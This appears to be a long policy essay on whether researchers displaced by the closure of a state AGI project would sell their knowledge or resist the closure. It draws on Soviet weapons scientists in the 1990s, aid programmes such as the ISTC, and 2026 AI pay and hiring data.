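# AI researchers' job prospects and the fear of unemployed experts after a state AGI project

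## Two fears about experts when a state programme closes

The unemployed-expert problem is the risk that experts who lose their work when a state programme ends will sell their knowledge or campaign to keep the programme going. It became a practical worry for governments in the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union collapsed and its weapons scientists' pay fell sharply. The same worry could arise over a state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Such a project would bring researchers and computing power together under government leadership. No government has yet disbanded one, and in the United States the idea is still a proposal.

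Suppose a government runs an AGI project for some years and then ends it. The money may have run out, or the project's leaders may have concluded that they could not control what they were about to build. Several thousand people, who between them know how to build the most capable models, now need other work. Perhaps a few hundred of them are core researchers, the number that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast for a US government project in the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness* (2024). The rest keep the computing clusters running, prepare data, test models or guard the site. Private companies pay well for many of these skills, whereas Soviet weapons designers had no such market. That difference may remove the danger, or it may only change the form the danger takes.

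### Sale and resistance

The fear of sale is that experts will sell their knowledge to someone the state wanted to keep it from. In the classic case, they do so because they need money. A weapons designer who has gone months without wages may start to consider an offer from a foreign government that he would once have refused. The obvious remedy is a better offer from someone harmless.

The fear of resistance is that staff will oppose the decision to close the programme. Those who expect to lose by it may lobby legislators, brief journalists, warn that a rival country will pull ahead, or drag out the handover. They resist because of what they would lose, and a well-paid expert who is not in need can still have a great deal to lose.

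Unemployment makes both problems worse, but a good job market should do more against resistance than against sale. A researcher who can easily get an equally good job has little reason to fight for the old one. But she takes her knowledge with her, and she need not steal a file or take a bribe to do so, since her new employer is paying for what she knows. A good market therefore speeds up dispersal, which here means the movement of a project's former staff, with their knowledge, to other employers.

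Easing one fear can therefore worsen the other. If a government bars former staff from working for any other AI developer, it limits the spread of their knowledge but gives all of them a reason to oppose closure. If it lets them work wherever they like, their opposition should soften, but the knowledge spreads. Both fears worsen when no lawful employer wants the staff, because they then have a motive to fight the closure and, if they lose, to consider offers from unlawful buyers.

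### What a person could do next

Much depends on each person's outside option, the best job that he or she could take if the present one ended. A researcher may turn down a better-paid job because its problems are duller, and the law may forbid her to accept an attractive offer. Outside options also differ widely within one project, since the inventor of a new training method and the technician who maintained the cooling system are in different job markets.

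The livelihood stake is the income and career a person would lose if a given limit on AI development took effect. It is roughly *W* − *V*, where *W* is the worth to her of her present work and *V* is the worth of the best work still open to her once the limit applies. If she was always free to leave but stayed, *W* was probably at least as large as the worth of her alternatives, so she usually loses something when the project closes, though perhaps very little. If security rules kept her from leaving, *V* may be larger than *W*, and she would be better off after the closure. The formula leaves out conviction, since people also defend a programme because they believe in it, and no salary elsewhere makes up for that.

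*V* depends largely on how many employers can use a person's skills. Since Gary Becker worked out the distinction in the 1960s, economists have separated general skills, which are useful to many employers, from specific skills, which are useful to one. Knowing how to keep a training run stable across many thousands of chips is fairly general, because every developer of large models has that problem. Knowing the quirks of one project's classified software is specific, and loses most of its value when the project shuts. Much of a warhead designer's expertise is limited in another way, because its only possible customers are states. AI researchers' skills are more general, which makes the researchers easier to re-employ but also makes their knowledge useful to a competitor.

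Some of that knowledge is tacit, which means people learn it by doing the work and find it hard to write down. An example is knowing which experiments fail and why. People take tacit knowledge with them when they leave, and a newcomer usually needs to spend time working with someone who has it to learn it. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes a model better or cheaper to train. It is often short enough to remember, so one conversation may be enough to pass it on. Searching bags at the gate can't stop people from leaving with either kind of knowledge. Restricted know-how is whatever the law or a contract forbids a person to pass on, whether it is written down or remembered.

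Under the US rule on deemed exports, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it. A former project scientist could therefore break export law by explaining a controlled method to a foreign colleague in California. How much this would restrict AI staff would depend on which methods the government controlled, and a state project would give it reason to control more of them.

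### How far a restraint reaches

A restraint is any deliberate limit on AI development, and its breadth determines which jobs remain. The narrowest restraint closes one project. Companies continue frontier AI work, meaning research and engineering that advances the most capable general-purpose models, and former staff can join them. A wider restraint limits all the developers in one country. The staff's general skills are still valuable, but the employers who would pay most for them at the frontier are now abroad, so the best offer may also be the one their government least wants them to accept. The broadest restraint is a halt, an agreement among major states to stop frontier AI development. Lawful frontier jobs then disappear nearly everywhere at once, leaving work in applied AI, safety research, finance or teaching, along with whatever jobs someone evading the agreement might offer.

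These cases are easy to confuse because a politician could describe any of them as "ending the AGI project". The same researcher, with the same skills and current pay, could have almost nothing at stake in the narrowest case and a great deal at stake in a halt.

### Proposals for a state AGI project

Companies currently build the frontier models. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that they do so with very little government oversight, whereas the state was involved in nuclear weapons and space exploration from early on.

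The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, made the plainest official call for a change in November 2024. The first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

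The Commission's plan was less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. Congress would authorise and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the project had to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch.

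The researchers' job prospects depend a good deal on who employs them. If the government buys the work under contract, they stay on a company's payroll, and their employer can move them to a commercial product when the contract ends, so few of them need become unemployed. If the government hires them directly or merges several companies into one body, they may have no employer to go back to.

Aschenbrenner expected something between the two. He predicted that some form of government project would be running by 2027 or 2028, though the military would not necessarily employ the researchers. He compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and thought that the leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort. The core team would move to a secure location and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced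 freedom to leave". Once the dangerous period had passed, he supposed, the companies in the consortium would turn to civilian uses, much as Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He was in effect forecasting a smooth move into civilian work. But Boeing remained a company throughout, so its example is a weaker guide to what would happen to researchers whose laboratories had merged, or to methods that the government still wanted to keep secret.

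Hastings-Woodhouse examined the most extreme case, a single project under direct government control, without taking a view on whether it was likely or desirable. She noted that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts and control the distribution of essential materials. Read literally, the Act might allow the government to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute how far its powers extend in practice. In that case, the project's staff would have no other frontier employer at home while it lasted, and whether they had one afterwards would depend on whether the government released the chips.

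She also proposed that the project should be able to stop. She wanted risk thresholds beyond which work must halt, emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could trigger, and an option to abandon the race if the evidence showed that nobody could build AGI safely. She suggested a team to develop ways of verifying international agreements that limit AI. A government that gave up its own project because AGI could not be built safely would be unlikely to invite private companies to continue the work. The reason for closure therefore tends to determine how widely AI work is restricted. Companies would keep hiring after a budget cut, but a finding of unacceptable danger would make national limits or a halt more likely, and staff have most to lose in those cases.

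It also places the staff close to the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse observed that the technical teams working directly with the models would be the first to know of a new risk, so she wanted reporting duties, a protected channel for dissent and safeguards for whistleblowers. Those safeguards address the fear of punishment, but they would not remove the fear that an alarming report might end its author's career in the field. Resistance to restraint could therefore begin with staff describing a test result a little too mildly, long before anyone lobbied Congress.

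Others dispute whether there should be a project at all, or what kind. Eric Schmidt (former Google chief executive), Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) and Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) argued against a Manhattan-style push, preferring deterrence, transparency and international cooperation (Fortune, 2025). In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) wanted a large national effort modelled on the Apollo programme, because Apollo drew in the whole of society. An effort spread over many institutions would probably leave fewer people dependent on one employer, but more people holding its secrets. Adam Thierer opposed government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), while the journalist Spencer Ackerman demanded public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize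 the AI Companies* (2026). Rebecca Gibbons argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misdirecting AI policy. Her warning also applies to lessons from weapons scientists, which hold for AI researchers only where the two workforces are alike in the relevant respect.

### What the US government has launched since

Several federal initiatives have names that could suggest a state AGI project. The largest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The government's site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes it as an effort to apply AI to science, joining 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). Officials have likened its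 urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), stressed that its purpose is not to train a bigger chatbot. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects that the Energy Department chose in July 2026 from more than 5,000 applications, while national laboratories lead 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. Most of the people involved thus work under institutions that existed before the Mission and would outlast it.

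The name "Super Intelligence" is even more misleading. In September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order changed only the vocabulary. On October 4, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It is a task force to coordinate policy, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. For their part, the companies voluntarily committed to four layers of safety controls, which Trump called "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). The companies kept control of frontier development, and Trump has opposed efforts to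 slow it.

The USCC has meanwhile turned to other matters. Its annual report of November 18, 2026 contains 30 recommendations. The AI recommendations in Radio Free Asia's summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), concern security checks on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and proof from chip exporters that sales to China do not crowd out American needs. Two years after the call for a Manhattan Project, the United States has coordination, research grants and voluntary promises, but no closed workforce of AGI researchers to disband.

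### Three possible answers

Any prediction about such a workforce therefore relies on inference from comparable cases. One possibility is that industry absorbs the staff harmlessly. This requires demand for many more people than a few famous researchers, and jobs that don't depend on what the staff are forbidden to reveal. A second is that former staff spread restricted know-how to private companies at home or laboratories abroad, perhaps without intending any betrayal. The third possibility is political. Staff with good alternatives may have little reason to resist restraint, in which case a government could close its project without internal opposition.

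The second and third answers can both be true, because a researcher with a job offer may take a secret to the new employer and may also find it easier to accept leaving. The first and third both depend on employers being free to keep hiring, and a halt would remove the employers that offer frontier work.

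## What Soviet weapons scientists did when their pay collapsed

The fear that experts will sell their secrets should apply most strongly to Soviet weapons scientists. Their pay collapsed, and few civilian employers wanted what they knew best, but several foreign governments did. If poor alternatives were enough to make experts sell secrets, we would expect many of these scientists to have done so.

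### The closed city as a labour market

Many of the nuclear staff lived in closed cities, which the Soviet Union built in remote places in the 1940s and 1950s. Barbed wire and guards surrounded them, and according to the Nuclear Museum, many residents never left. Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal explained in their introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001) that visitors needed a special pass and residents needed official permission to leave. The cities did not appear on any map. Each took its name from a provincial centre and a postal code, such as Chelyabinsk-45, although the centre could be hundreds of kilometres away.

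The state made up for the isolation with higher pay, generally free housing, and better food than most Soviet citizens could buy. These privileges attracted top graduates from the best universities. They also made people very dependent on one employer. A physicist who fell out with his institute had no rival institute in town to join. The missile enterprises were less isolated, since they were in or near open cities.

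State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Sharon Weiner, who studied the American aid programmes, described the effects on weapons scientists in *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (2011). In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, director of one of the main warhead design institutes, killed himself, partly out of shame that his staff had gone five months without wages. When wages were paid, they averaged about $30 a month. Thousands of workers at other sites went on strike, and some scientists travelled to Moscow to protest. They were demanding back wages and higher pay, so their protests are only weak evidence about the other fear, that staff will fight to keep a programme alive.

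Russia never disbanded its nuclear weapons programme. It planned to keep thousands of warheads and needed people to maintain them, so many enterprises cut pay but kept their staff. Workers got by on subsidised flats and heating, second jobs and home-grown potatoes. Anyone who moved away risked losing the subsidies, which made even a badly paid job hard to leave.

Private employers had trouble both operating in the closed cities and getting into them. Yevgeny Kulbatsky ran a packaging company in the closed city of Snezhinsk with some start-up money from the British government. He complained in Slate's *Who Moved My Nuke?* that a state enterprise would pay the same salary to someone who drank tea for eight hours a day. State payrolls also included "dead souls", employees who never turned up. The access restrictions that helped protect secrets also kept out businesses that might have hired the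 people who knew them. The security services could refuse outside investors entry without giving a reason, and NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* named restricted access, remoteness and unstable law as the main obstacles to private investment.

### What scientists told researchers they would do

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist of migration, surveyed staff in five nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. He gained access to cities still closed to Western scholars. More than 62% of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month.

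| Share of those surveyed | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Reported worse living or economic conditions since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Wanted to work abroad or emigrate | 14% | 25% |

On these measures the nuclear staff were worse off, yet fewer of them wanted to leave. The questions may have been worded differently, and residents of a closed city may have thought emigration too unrealistic to wish for. Still, if hardship alone drove people abroad, the nuclear staff should have been more likely to want to leave.

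The 25% who wanted to leave Russia also did not necessarily want to build bombs for a dictator, since an engineer who hoped for a job in Germany would be counted among them. The most worrying result in Tikhonov's survey was that 21% of missile specialists said they would work in another country's military complex. One respondent among the nuclear staff did not care where he went as long as someone paid him, because "I will be working, not robbing or killing". When the study appeared, RFE/RL (2001) reported it as evidence of a looming proliferation threat.

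In 2002 and 2003, Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. Ball presented the results in a December 2004 lecture, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* About 21% of the scientists said they would consider moving to a state such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The figure was 12% among those who had received Western research grants and 25% among those who never had. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

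The published article, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), also put the overall share at one-fifth. However, the lecture's figures are slightly inconsistent. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, so the overall share should be the average of 12% and 25%, which is 18.5%. Rounding cannot explain a gap that large, but missing answers or weighting might.

There are larger reasons for caution about the survey. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out the warhead designers whom Western governments feared most. The ISTC programme funded the survey, which was meant to assess the programme's effects. Scientists who said they would consider working in Iran had not necessarily tried to go, and those who hoped for another American grant had a reason to say they never would.

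The grants also weren't awarded at random. Scientists who win Western money tend to have Western contacts and do work that interests Western colleagues, and they might have had little interest in a job in North Korea even without a grant. American officials also screened out proposals from institutes that worked with Iran in sensitive areas, which would tend to reduce the number of winners willing to work there even if the grants changed nobody's mind. Scientists who applied and failed would be a fairer comparison group, because they had also sought Western money. They made up 12% of the sample, but the lecture combined them with the 38% who had never applied.

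Ball and Gerber also found that scientists in and around Moscow, where other work was easiest to find, were less willing to go. Those with a background in weapons research were neither more nor less willing than the rest. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, an attitude that a model based on pay alone would leave out.

### Paying scientists for civilian work

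In 1992, long before these surveys, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which some writers now propose to copy for AI. It began funding projects in 1994, and a sister centre in Kiev followed a year later. The founders planned to support scientists for only a few years because they expected the Russian economy to provide other jobs soon.

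*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the money reached scientists. A team wrote a proposal for peaceful research, such as work on cancer drugs, reactor safety or cleaning up pollution. Their government had to approve it and certify that the senior members were weapons experts. The centre then passed the proposal to the funding countries, and each chose what it would pay for. American reviewers checked that the science was sound, that the work could not help an offensive weapons programme, and that senior weapons scientists made up at least half of the team. The centre paid participants directly into their personal bank accounts, and the institute could take at most 10% of the project's cost for overheads such as heat and electricity.

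Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. Someone who worked four and a half months a year on a project would have earned roughly $2,000, more than three years' pay at $50 a month. By October 1999 the Moscow centre had funded 835 projects worth $231 million and given work to some 24,000 scientists and engineers (Parrish and Robinson, *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, 2000).

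The work was mostly part-time, however. Three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 spent four and a half months or less on them, and some spent only a few days. The agreements did not let auditors ask what the scientists did for the rest of the year. About 6,500 senior scientists took part that year, between 9% and 22% of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000. Russia could also keep whole institutes out of the projects, because the host government had to approve every proposal. GAO noted that four biological institutes under the defence ministry had never submitted one.

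The centres also hoped to interest private companies in the research. By March 2001, companies had contributed $9.3 million of the $328.5 million that the two centres had received for projects, or under 3%. Glenn Schweitzer, who worked on scientific cooperation with Russia, wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that most projects were too close to basic research for investors who wanted a quick return. The Russian government could not afford to take them over either, so many ended when the first grant ran out.

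### Whether small grants changed careers

A programme for civilian scientists provides better evidence on the effect of money. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any basic scientist in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three articles in good journals since 1988 and met a few simple conditions. More than 26,000 scientists received the grant. In *Saving Soviet Science* (2011), the economist Ina Ganguli used the publication rule to estimate its effect.

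Ganguli compared scientists on either side of the eligibility line, because grant winners had published more than everyone else to begin with. For example, a physicist with three articles qualified if the first appeared in 1988 but not if it appeared in 1987. Such scientists were otherwise much alike, so a gap that opened between them after 1993 was probably due to the grant. Eligibility raised the chance of getting the money by only about 15 percentage points, partly because many eligible scientists never applied, so she scaled up the gaps to allow for this. A jump of 0.4 articles at the line, divided by 0.15, implies about 2.6 extra articles for each grant received. Using her full statistical model, she estimated a gain of 1.9 articles for 1994 to 1997, from a base of 1.7.

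The grant also kept people in science. About half of the scientists who just missed the cutoff were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and receiving the grant raised that share by about 40 percentage points. That estimate is rough, because it is a large effect inferred from a modest jump at the cutoff. But the published version, Ganguli (2017), also found that the grants kept scientists in the field and more than doubled the output of those near the cutoff.

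Outside Moscow, the grant had a large effect on whether people stayed in science, but in Moscow it had none. Ganguli pointed out that the capital had more jobs outside science and more sources of research money, and that $500 bought less there. The grant did reduce emigration by 32 percentage points among Moscow scientists who kept publishing. A second grant, of $1,000 for the research teams of the most cited scientists, seems to have had the opposite effect, making it easier for team leaders to move abroad.

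The study covered basic researchers, not bomb designers, and nobody measured whether the grant stopped anyone from selling secrets. But it shows that a small sum can change the course of a career when pay has almost vanished, which makes it more plausible that Western grants caused at least part of the difference that Ball and Gerber found. Soros wanted to save Soviet science, so he saw a physicist who became a shopkeeper as a loss, but a government worried about bombs might see that physicist as one of the safer cases.

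### Who received the money

American auditors found that a good deal of the non-proliferation money went to people who posed little risk. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, a sister scheme to the ISTC. More than half of the about 6,450 people paid in 97 projects never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. The projects also paid 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were too young to have contributed to Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, nearly the opposite of the scheme's purpose.

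The scheme's record on permanent jobs was doubtful too. The Energy Department credited it with 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs, but relied on companies and institutes to report them in good faith. At one institute with a reported 350 jobs, officials told GAO the true number was 160, most of them part-time.

The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* attributed the schemes' drift towards younger staff to what officials could easily count. Finding a civilian career for a 55-year-old weapons engineer was slow and often failed, whereas signing up another research participant gave an agency a number to show Congress. The younger staff had skills the new economy could use and expected to stay in the weapons complex anyway. The Pentagon, meanwhile, chose the lowest bidders as American partners for converting Russian arms plants, and many of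 them made cheap consumer goods. One scientist compared this to asking the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to make nappies. The schemes could report that they had "engaged" tens of thousands of people, but never that they had created more than a few thousand jobs.

These efforts had cost the United States more than $1.2 billion by 2008, and Weiner judged their overall record to be mixed. Temporary pay reached thousands of experts and kept some institutes running in the worst years, but attempts to create lasting civilian work mostly failed. So if scientists rarely sold their knowledge, good civilian jobs from the aid programmes cannot be the main reason.

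### How many sold what they knew

The clearest known attempt to emigrate was in 1992, when a group of missile experts from Miass boarded a plane in Moscow bound for Pyongyang and the authorities took them off at the last minute. Some of them had apparently visited North Korea earlier to look at working and living conditions. Pikayev and Wolfsthal, writing in 2001, knew of no other attempt by a large group and had seen no concrete evidence that individual specialists had emigrated to states like North Korea. They mentioned an unconfirmed report that three experts from a former Soviet country had defected to the Taliban.

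Other cases are less clear. In 1998 two American journalists found Iranian business cards at several former biological weapons institutes near Moscow and heard talk of salaries of $5,000 a month. Two of their interviewees knew of about half a dozen colleagues who had travelled to Iran. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet in which a Hong Kong firm claimed to have files on hundreds of Soviet rocket and nuclear experts willing to work abroad. Six years later he still did not know whether it had placed any of them. He also cited reports that Chinese aerospace enterprises had recruited retired weapons specialists in the Urals. The best-known suspect, the former Soviet weapons scientist Vyacheslav Danilenko, came to public notice only in 2011, when news reports linked him to Iran's nuclear programme. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) argued that the affair showed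 how hard it is to tell who is a weapons expert, let alone who is inclined to sell their expertise.

Scientists could also pass on their expertise without emigrating. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Parrish and Robinson called this kind of leak "brain drain through training". The teachers had jobs and did not need to travel. Schweitzer thought scientists were most likely to pass on information during short, officially approved trips abroad, and suspected that the security services might relax their rules if Moscow liked the price. Giving the scientist a better job would not prevent such a sale, because the state itself allows it.

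Few of the feared departures are known to have happened. Schweitzer estimated that about 60,000 former Soviet specialists had skills that a state trying to build weapons of mass destruction might want: 30,000 from aerospace, 20,000 from the nuclear complex and 10,000 from chemical and biological work. If 21% of them would have considered going, the share Ball and Gerber found, that would be more than 12,000 people. Those known to have gone or tried to go are one planeload and a handful of individuals, plus an unknown number who left on contracts. In 1996, 4,084 Russian researchers of all kinds were working abroad on temporary assignments, and Schweitzer guessed that several hundred of them were in countries that worried the West. He did not know how many had ever worked on weapons.

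More sales of weapons knowledge must have taken place than are known, because successful ones stay secret and a phone call or a fax leaves little trace. Even a few can matter, since one experienced engineer may save a foreign programme years of failed tests. But the mass exodus that newspapers predicted in 1992 did not happen, and it would have been hard to hide if it had.

### Why so few went

John Parachini, David Mosher and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in 2005 that the usual supply-and-demand model overlooks the barriers and disincentives that kept the number of actual cases low. Let *V* again be the value of a person's best lawful alternative, *S* the value of an unlawful offer, and *C* everything that discourages the person from accepting, including the risk of prison, the difficulty of moving a family and a bad conscience. The person accepts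 only if *S* > *V* + *C*, but the usual model omits *C* and compares *S* with *V* alone.

The sums support the objection. An Iranian offer of $5,000 a month was a hundred times a wage of $50. A science-centre project paid perhaps $450 a month for full-time work, which closed only about 8% of the gap between the wage and the offer. No Western grant could outbid such an offer. A grant could still matter a great deal, because a few hundred dollars a month was enough to feed a family, but something besides money must have held most people back.

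Other evidence suggests what held the scientists back. The closed cities controlled movement, and the security services were still watching the airports in 1992. Most of the closed cities stayed closed after the crisis. Russian Life (2020) counted 38 closed territories in Russia, including the nuclear city of Sarov. Schweitzer credited loyalty to Russia and to the institutes, and thought that many biologists did not want to live in countries where their science was less advanced. Physicists at struggling Moscow institutes, who were ready to repair video recorders for a living, told reporters that they had turned down approaches from the Middle East. They would probably not have admitted accepting, but Schweitzer was also a little surprised that such poverty had not produced more interest.

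Many others may never have received an offer. A foreign recruiter had to find the right specialist among nearly a million people with some connection to Soviet weapons. Most of them knew little that the recruiter's own scientists did not already know.

Parachini and colleagues also argued that the danger extended beyond scientists to skilled technicians, retirees and key support staff. In the early 1990s, US officials commonly assumed that only about 500 people posed a danger: 200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists and 100 people in chemical and biological work. Schweitzer thought this was badly wrong because most countries of concern already had people to lead a weapons programme but lacked the engineers and technicians who could make a design work. Aid that favoured senior scientists did least for some of the people those countries would want to hire.

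### The many who left science

Far more people took ordinary jobs than joined foreign weapons programmes. Schweitzer estimated that roughly a third of the 60,000 were still making weapons in the late 1990s, a third were looking for civilian uses for their skills, often with foreign grants, and a third had retired or gone into trade or other business. One Moscow missile-defence institute shrank from more than 10,000 employees to 2,500 and survived by renting four floors to Chinese leather and fur traders. Over 95% of the researchers who were looking for a new profession stayed in Russia.

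Civilian science lost people in the same way. According to Russian government estimates cited by Ganguli, the number of researchers fell between 1991 and 1993 by 31% in industrial science and 35% in higher education, but by only 6.5% in the prestigious Academy of Sciences. In a study of the 1990s, Dezhina and Graham (2002) found that many leading scientists had taken top positions abroad and thousands of others had left science.

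Local conditions seem to have affected which scientists could start businesses. Schweitzer quoted a 1998 claim by a city journal in Obninsk, a nuclear research centre within reach of Moscow, that one resident in ten had a private business. The figure was local promotion and counted pensioners and children, so it doesn't show how many nuclear scientists became entrepreneurs. But entrepreneurs in Obninsk did not have to ask the security services to let customers in, as Kulbatsky did in Snezhinsk.

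These jobs offered some protection against the sale of weapons secrets. A former weapons designer who sold furs or mended car electronics could feed his family without passing on anything about warheads, his new employer had no use for the secrets, and his knowledge slowly went out of date. But Schweitzer worried that specialists who had left their institutes were harder to track, and the pensioners in the Urals whom Chinese firms reportedly approached had left theirs. No one has compared how often those who left and those who stayed sold what they knew, so the case for ordinary jobs rests on the small number of known sales among the very large number of people who changed occupation.

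Computer programmers were an exception to the general waste of skill. According to Schweitzer, those who emigrated easily found jobs that used their talents, while many other emigrants were glad of any challenging work. American aid helped to open computing centres in Sarov and Snezhinsk. Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* described private initiative and foreign investment as the closed cities' lifeline, and Wolfsthal's example was the chip-maker Intel. A company like Intel could hire a weapons programmer for his general skill without using his knowledge of bomb physics, whereas an AI developer that hired a former state AGI researcher would have a use for both his skill and the secrets he knew.

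## How strong the demand for AI specialists is, and whom it covers

An AI researcher on an American government salary in late 2026 could multiply their pay by joining a company and doing much the same work, whereas a Soviet weapons scientist in the 1990s usually had to leave his country or his field to do so. This describes the prospects of a successful researcher, though. A state AGI project would also employ electricians, guards and recent graduates, and companies want some of these people far more than others.

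### What companies pay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) takes the figure from the company's updated share prospectus and puts the average cost at $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year, for a workforce of roughly 5,300. The average covers lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers, and a few very large share awards probably raise it above what a typical employee gets.

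The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff in the United States, tops out just under $200,000 a year. Anthropic's average cost per employee is more than six times that. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the federal figure covers only salary and leaves out benefits such as pensions. Congress could let a project pay above the scale, and a contractor could set its own rates. But a researcher who stayed in a government project on an ordinary federal salary might be giving up a million dollars a year, so she would have to value the job mostly for something other than money. If the project closed, she could earn much more elsewhere and still feel worse off.

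Chinese companies pay their best people on a similar scale. In the Tech星球 (Tech Planet) report *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), a recruiter called Allen recalled placing a core engineer at an AI model start-up for 4 million yuan a year, then close to the top of the market. Late in 2025, one large company began offering core staff at the leading model developers three times their pay. One start-up raised its core staff's pay to around 10 million yuan to keep them. Many core engineers at ByteDance's Seed team, DeepSeek and Kimi now reach that level within three to five years of graduating, and Allen thought it would take at least 20 million yuan to hire a core DeepSeek researcher.

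| Position | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Top of the US General Schedule | just under $200,000 |
| US president | $400,000 |
| Core engineer at a Chinese model start-up, before the bidding of late 2025 | about $560,000 |
| Average cost of an Anthropic employee | $1.28 million |
| Core engineer at ByteDance Seed, DeepSeek or Kimi | $1.39 million or more |
| Core DeepSeek researcher with outside offers | $2.78 million or more |

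The Chinese figures come mostly from recruiters, who have a reason to make the market sound strong. The figures also combine cash with shares that may never be worth their stated value, and they cover only successful candidates. Allen said that when the market was hot, a candidate who scored 60 or 70 out of 100 could get an offer, but employers now pay only for those who score 80 or 90.

### How quickly people move

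On June 18, 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models, announced that he was joining OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began, and that it "only took 10 years" (Moyo (2026), *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Google had paid about $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back from a start-up he had founded, and he left again within two years, according to TMTPost's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). In the week of his announcement, Google also lost John Jumper, who led its protein-structure system AlphaFold, to Anthropic (Southern (2026), *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). A researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after a year, according to Kabir.

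In China, Tech星球 counted more than 100 moves by senior AI staff in a year and said the count was incomplete. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Tencent also lost a chief research scientist after less than nine months. But DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, kept nearly all their core people, even though rivals would have paid heavily for them.

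All of these people went from one job to another, and reporters learned of the moves only after the negotiations were over. Their cases show that a researcher with a public reputation can change employers almost at will. They are much weaker evidence of how soon an unknown engineer would find work if her project closed and several thousand colleagues lost their jobs on the same day.

### Whether the market could take a whole project

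*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates how many people do frontier AI work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, needed to know whether inspectors could keep track of the researchers. They added up the contributors that six developers had listed for recent models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 544 for three Chinese models together, for a total of 2,708. Anthropic and xAI publish no such lists, so the paper raises the estimate to around 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. This figure is rough and probably too low by now, given how fast the companies have grown.

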